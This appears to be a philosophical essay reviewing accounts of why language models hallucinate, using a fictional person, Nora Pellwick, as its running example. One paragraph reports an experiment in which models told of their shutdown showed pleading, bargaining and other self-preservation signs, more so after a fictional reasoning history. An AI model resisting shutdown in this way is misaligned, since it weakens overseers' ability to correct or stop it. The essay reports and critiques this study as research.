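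A researcher should then be able to trace the false details to the people whose patterns overlap most with Pellwick's. Weakening those patterns should remove the details. The details may come from different people, so they may be inconsistent. For example, the publication date given for Pellwick's book on seagrass might be earlier than her date of birth.

Some of the research that Mácha reviews supports this explanation. In 2021 Nicola De Cao and colleagues corrected a language model that had given "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. After the correction, the model was less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia, as we would expect if the two facts share weights. Other researchers found that hallucinations become more frequent the more common facts outnumber rare ones in the training data, which also looks like interference. But they also found that larger models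 hallucinate more, which is harder to explain as interference because a larger model has more room to keep its patterns apart.

Giving the patterns more room should reduce blending because they would overlap less, but that overlap also lets a network apply what it learns about chimpanzees to gorillas. With a separate store of facts, the network could keep its overlapping patterns and look up the details.

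### No false state at all

Beckmann and colleagues, following Merleau-Ponty, compared a trained network to a habit. On their view, when asked about a person, the model habitually continues with a biography, and it does so for Pellwick just as it does for Michael Jordan. The reply is false because it doesn't match what Pellwick does in Leeds, not because a state inside the model stands for the wrong profession.

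If that is right, researchers should find many influences on the next word, but no internal state they could correct to change the answers to several different questions at once. Developers would have to retrain the model so that it habitually refuses questions about unfamiliar names, or check its output against an outside source.

| Explanation | What went wrong | What researchers should find | Remedy |
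|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong filler | The model attached another person's profession to Pellwick | One edit changes every answer that depends on her profession | Correct the binding |
| Empty form | The model filled each role with something likely | The roles stay the same while the fillers vary | Allow empty roles, or use a database |
| Distorted map | Her region of the map is out of shape | Her neighbours' biographies have related errors | Correct the region |
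| Blank map | The model read a position that carries no information | Moving her pattern changes the whole biography in step | Decline to answer in thinly covered regions |
| Blend | Similar patterns contributed details | The details come from several overlapping patterns | More room, or a separate store of facts |
| No representation | A habit produced an unsuitable reply | No single state controls the related answers | Retrain the habit, or check the output |

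Some of these explanations can be true together. For example, a model might fill a blank part of its map by blending the people nearby. The details of the biography can help somewhat to tell the two explanations apart. They should agree with one another if the model reads them all from one position on the map, but they could conflict if they come from several people.

### Reading the error and correcting it

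Millière and Buckner describe a test of whether a false inner state caused a wrong output. In their hypothetical example, a model produces a plural verb for a singular subject. A researcher first checks whether a probe classifies the subject as plural from the model's activations. If it does, the researcher changes the activations so that the probe would classify the subject as singular, while leaving the other information in them intact. If the model now produces a singular verb, this is evidence that it misrepresented the subject's number and that this caused the mistake.

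One corrected sentence wouldn't prove much, so Millière and Buckner also ask whether the model's errors generally go with a false inner state. Suppose that a model sees 1,000 sentences with singular subjects and chooses a plural verb in 50 of them. The probe reads "plural" in 40 of these 50 sentences, but in only 19 of the 950 that the model got right. Correcting the state in the 40 sentences fixes the verb in 36. This would be a good case that misrepresentation caused most of the errors. (In the 19 other sentences, either the probe misread the activations or something else in the model made up for the false state.)

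In the remaining 10 sentences, the inner state was right and the output was wrong. Millière and Buckner call this a malfunction in using information, as opposed to gathering it. Teaching the model more facts won't help, and researchers have to find out what outweighed the information it already had. The error also isn't a lie, because a lie requires an aim to mislead, and a common phrase might have had more influence on the next word. Many of the wrong answers that Orgad and colleagues studied may be of this type, though they didn't test this by editing activations.

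Pellwick's biography is harder to test than verb agreement. You can tell from a sentence whether its subject is singular, but the model never had any information about what Pellwick does, so the researcher would have to supply "dentist" in the edit. If the model then outputs "dentist", the edit may only have made that word more likely. A better test is to make the edit and ask a different question, such as whether Pellwick treats patients.

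The answer also depends on when the researcher looks at the model's states. The model may have no state that represents Pellwick as a marine biologist until it has produced the words "marine biologist". Those words then become part of the text it is processing, and its later states may well represent her as one. A single reply could therefore begin as a guess that isn't based on any such representation and continue as a misrepresentation.

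### When the capital moves to Kraków

To apply this test, a researcher has to know which value of the inner state would be correct, and that depends on what the state is for. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news gets little attention, so most people still complete "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", and a language model that nobody has retrained does the same. The model's answer is wrong if its task is to answer questions about capitals, but right if its task is to predict what people write.

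These tasks can require very different probabilities. Suppose that 95% of new texts have "Warsaw" and 5% have "Kraków", the true answer. Training on text reduces a model's average surprise at the next word. That average is about 0.29 bits for a model that gives "Warsaw" a probability of 95% and "Kraków" 5%, and about 4.1 bits for a model that reverses those probabilities. Further training on these texts would make the second model less confident in the true answer.

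Like Mollo and Millière, Williams determines a model's task from its training, and treats training on people's ratings as a reason to judge its answers by their truth. Two models trained differently could therefore have identical activations and produce the same word, but only one would have made a mistake.

This affects both outcomes of the test. Williams describes a text-predicting model continuing a passage by someone bad at geography. The model might represent the real capital and then adjust its output to give a different one. Its inner state would be right and its output false, but nothing would have malfunctioned. Williams also points out that Chen and colleagues studied models trained only to predict text, yet marked the models' answers against real geography. By Williams's standard, they should have measured how probable the answers were.

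If Poland's government moved from Warsaw to another city, the model's answer "Warsaw" would become false, but its activations would be the same the day before and the day after. Looking inside the model can show which state produces "Warsaw", but to call that state an error we also need facts about Poland and a view about the state's function.

A proof by Ziwei Xu and colleagues, which Mácha discusses, shows this in an extreme form. It defines a hallucination as any departure from a function that gives the one correct output for every input, then constructs that function so that every language model departs from it on infinitely many inputs. Mácha accepts the proof but notes that models also hallucinate in tasks unrelated to its self-referential construction. The proof shows that there is a standard no model can meet, but not that this is why a model gets a dentist's profession wrong.

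Pellwick's biography may be a success by the standard of predicting text, because it is much like the biographies people write, but it is a failure by the standard of an assistant whose training rewarded true answers. Millière and Buckner add that designers' intentions may give some artificial systems their functions, which would make the biography a failure for any model sold as a source of information. These judgments aren't arbitrary, but they depend on more than the model's activations.

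### Is "bullshit" a better word?

The word "hallucination" came into language-model research from computer vision. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (Šekrst 2026) reports that researchers first used it for image generators that produced distorted or invented objects. In people, a hallucination is an experience of something that isn't there. Mácha complains that the word therefore suggests language models perceive things, and that they have the truth but misperceive it. He prefers "confabulation" or "fabrication" but keeps "hallucination" because it is customary. *Learning from AI's Bullshit* objects that the word makes false outputs sound like defects, even though a system that produces them is working as designed.

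In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) propose replacing the word "hallucination" with "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. For Frankfurt, a liar cares about the truth enough to hide it, while a bullshitter is indifferent to it. ChatGPT's designers made it produce text that looks like a statement of fact, and Hicks and colleagues argue that the program can't care whether the text is true.

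They distinguish two ways of being a bullshitter and claim that language models clearly meet at least one of the definitions. Frankfurt writes, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about his "enterprise", meaning what he is up to. Not insisting on both definitions helps their case, because it is much harder to show that a language model tries to do this than that it is indifferent to truth. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* rejects the comparison altogether because a language model isn't an agent. Mácha similarly holds that a human bullshitter could tell the truth if he wanted to, whereas a model has no concept of truth to disregard.

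Hicks and colleagues are right that a true answer and a false one can come from the same process, and that training on text doesn't reward truth as such. But they infer too readily how a model works from how developers train it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal, which familiar names switch off, is only a rough safeguard against false answers, but there would be no reason for it in a model wholly indifferent to truth. "Bullshit" also covers both the correct answer about Michael Jordan and the invented one about Batkin, so it can't explain why a model gets one right and the other wrong.

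### Are propositions missing?

Mácha thinks the dispute over the word "hallucination" distracts from the real problem. A claim that is true or false, such as that Paris is the capital of France, is a proposition. Language models represent meaning at the level of tokens, and no token is true or false. Mácha argues that a system has to represent truth to avoid falsehood, and has to represent propositions to represent truth. Better training data wouldn't solve this, because a model trained only on true sentences could still recombine their parts into a false one.

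The proposed remedy is to give each *atomic proposition* a separate vector. Mácha takes the term from Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, where the truth of one such proposition never settles the truth of another. Correcting a network's error about the capital of Namibia would then not change what it represents about Moscow.

Mácha concedes that current models do represent atomic propositions, but says that each is spread over a vast number of vectors. This greatly weakens the argument, because Smolensky showed with tensor products that a proposition can be spread over shared units and still be recoverable. If propositions are present in a distributed form, the complaint is really that they interfere with one another, and the side effects of correcting facts are good evidence that they do.

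The premise about truth is also doubtful, because a pocket calculator gives correct sums without representing any of them as true or false. A system that discusses everything may need more than a calculator does, but that requires a separate argument. And a model that did represent propositions could still have a vector for the proposition that Pellwick is a marine biologist. Mácha accepts this and presents the remedy as necessary but not sufficient.

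Another problem is that Mácha assumes every vector in a model's space is independent of every other. If there are more propositions than dimensions, the vectors would be in superposition, and interference would return.

Wittgenstein gave up the search for atomic propositions after he noticed that some apparently simple propositions exclude one another. Mácha mentions this difficulty and hopes that models with billions of parameters may help to overcome it. But the difficulty affects the sort of facts that models invent, such as birth years. If Pellwick was born in 1952, she wasn't born in 1953. A store that treated the two birth years as independent propositions could contain both.

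### A taxonomy from Heidegger

In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that models hallucinate because they lack the background of time, mood, practical concern and inherited culture against which people understand things. Dreyfus used Martin Heidegger's account of everyday skill to criticise earlier AI, and Ackermann and Emanuilov apply Heidegger's ideas to the transformer. In a transformer, they say, tokens relate only to other tokens, so nothing rules out a sentence that fits its topic but couldn't be true.

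They sort errors by which part of this background is missing. A model without a sense of time may describe what Aristotle learned from Galileo, and one without a practical grasp of objects may have someone reach for sunscreen in heavy rain. They separate these from failures of reasoning, where a model repeats patterns of inference from its training text and goes wrong on unfamiliar ones. Pellwick's biography would belong under "disclosure", their heading for facts assembled from what sounds plausible.

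As evidence, they present one GPT-4 output for each of seven categories. In one, Marie Curie discovers nuclear fission in 1950. In another, a man finishes his coffee, puts on his coat, picks up a vacuum cleaner and goes to the opera. They don't report how often GPT-4 answered such prompts sensibly, or how it did on prompts that need none of this background. Several of the outputs aren't false claims. For example, the man with the vacuum cleaner is a character in a story the model was asked to continue, so there is no fact about him to get wrong.

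They also ran an experiment on 12 models, with ten trials in each of three conditions. They told each model it would be shut down, either with no other context, after a fictional history of reasoning, or after a reminder that it had no self or goals. An automatic scorer looked for pleading, bargaining and other signs of self-preservation. The fictional history increased these signs in 10 of the 12 models, and the reminder reduced them in most. The experiment shows that context affects how models respond to a shutdown notice, but it didn't measure factual errors, so it can't show that hallucinations fall into Heidegger's categories.

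The theory also depends on the claim that a transformer must always continue. It must produce a next token, but the tokens can spell out "I don't know", as Claude's did for Batkin. Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge that a model which puts Aristotle after Galileo often gives the right dates when prompted for them directly. This suggests that the error is a malfunction in using information the model has, rather than a missing sense of time.

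They attribute the improvement in newer models to added filters and tools that hide the underlying limit. If they treat every success as masking and every failure as confirmation, no result could count against the theory. To their credit, they call their study illustrative and suggest a fairer test, checking whether errors in models without such additions cluster in the categories they predict. The taxonomy remains a list of hypotheses until someone runs that test.

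### Does hallucination require representation?

The critics of the word discussed so far treat hallucination as a sign that something is missing. *Modelling Empty Representations* (2017), by the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski, argues that hallucination is a reason to believe in representations. The paper discusses people with Charles Bonnet syndrome, who have lost some of their sight and see things that aren't there. Someone who rejects representations can call this a failure to perceive, or a loss of contact with the world. Miłkowski replies that neither description explains the character of what these patients experience. A loss can explain why they see less, but not why they see these particular things. Miłkowski turns instead to a computational model in which the brain generates the content itself.

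The same challenge applies to Pellwick's biography. The model's lack of contact with her explains why it couldn't give the right details, but not why it gave Plymouth, 1952 and seagrass. An account on which models have only habits must explain both.

A language model's hallucinations, though, might be explained without representation. A program could pick a profession, a town and a year from three lists and print a detailed false biography without representing anyone, and its readers would supply the meaning. This reply doesn't work for Charles Bonnet syndrome, because a patient's hallucination isn't a text that readers interpret. Miłkowski's argument therefore doesn't automatically carry over to language models.

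The three lists wouldn't explain why the details fit together, as they do for a marine biologist from Plymouth with a book on seagrass. The coherence might come from the text itself, since each new word depends on the words before it. A researcher could rule this out by asking about Nora Pellwick's profession, birthplace and book in separate conversations. If the answers still fit together, and one edit to the activations at her name changed all three, lists and habits of phrasing would be poor explanations, and the model would have a false representation of Pellwick.
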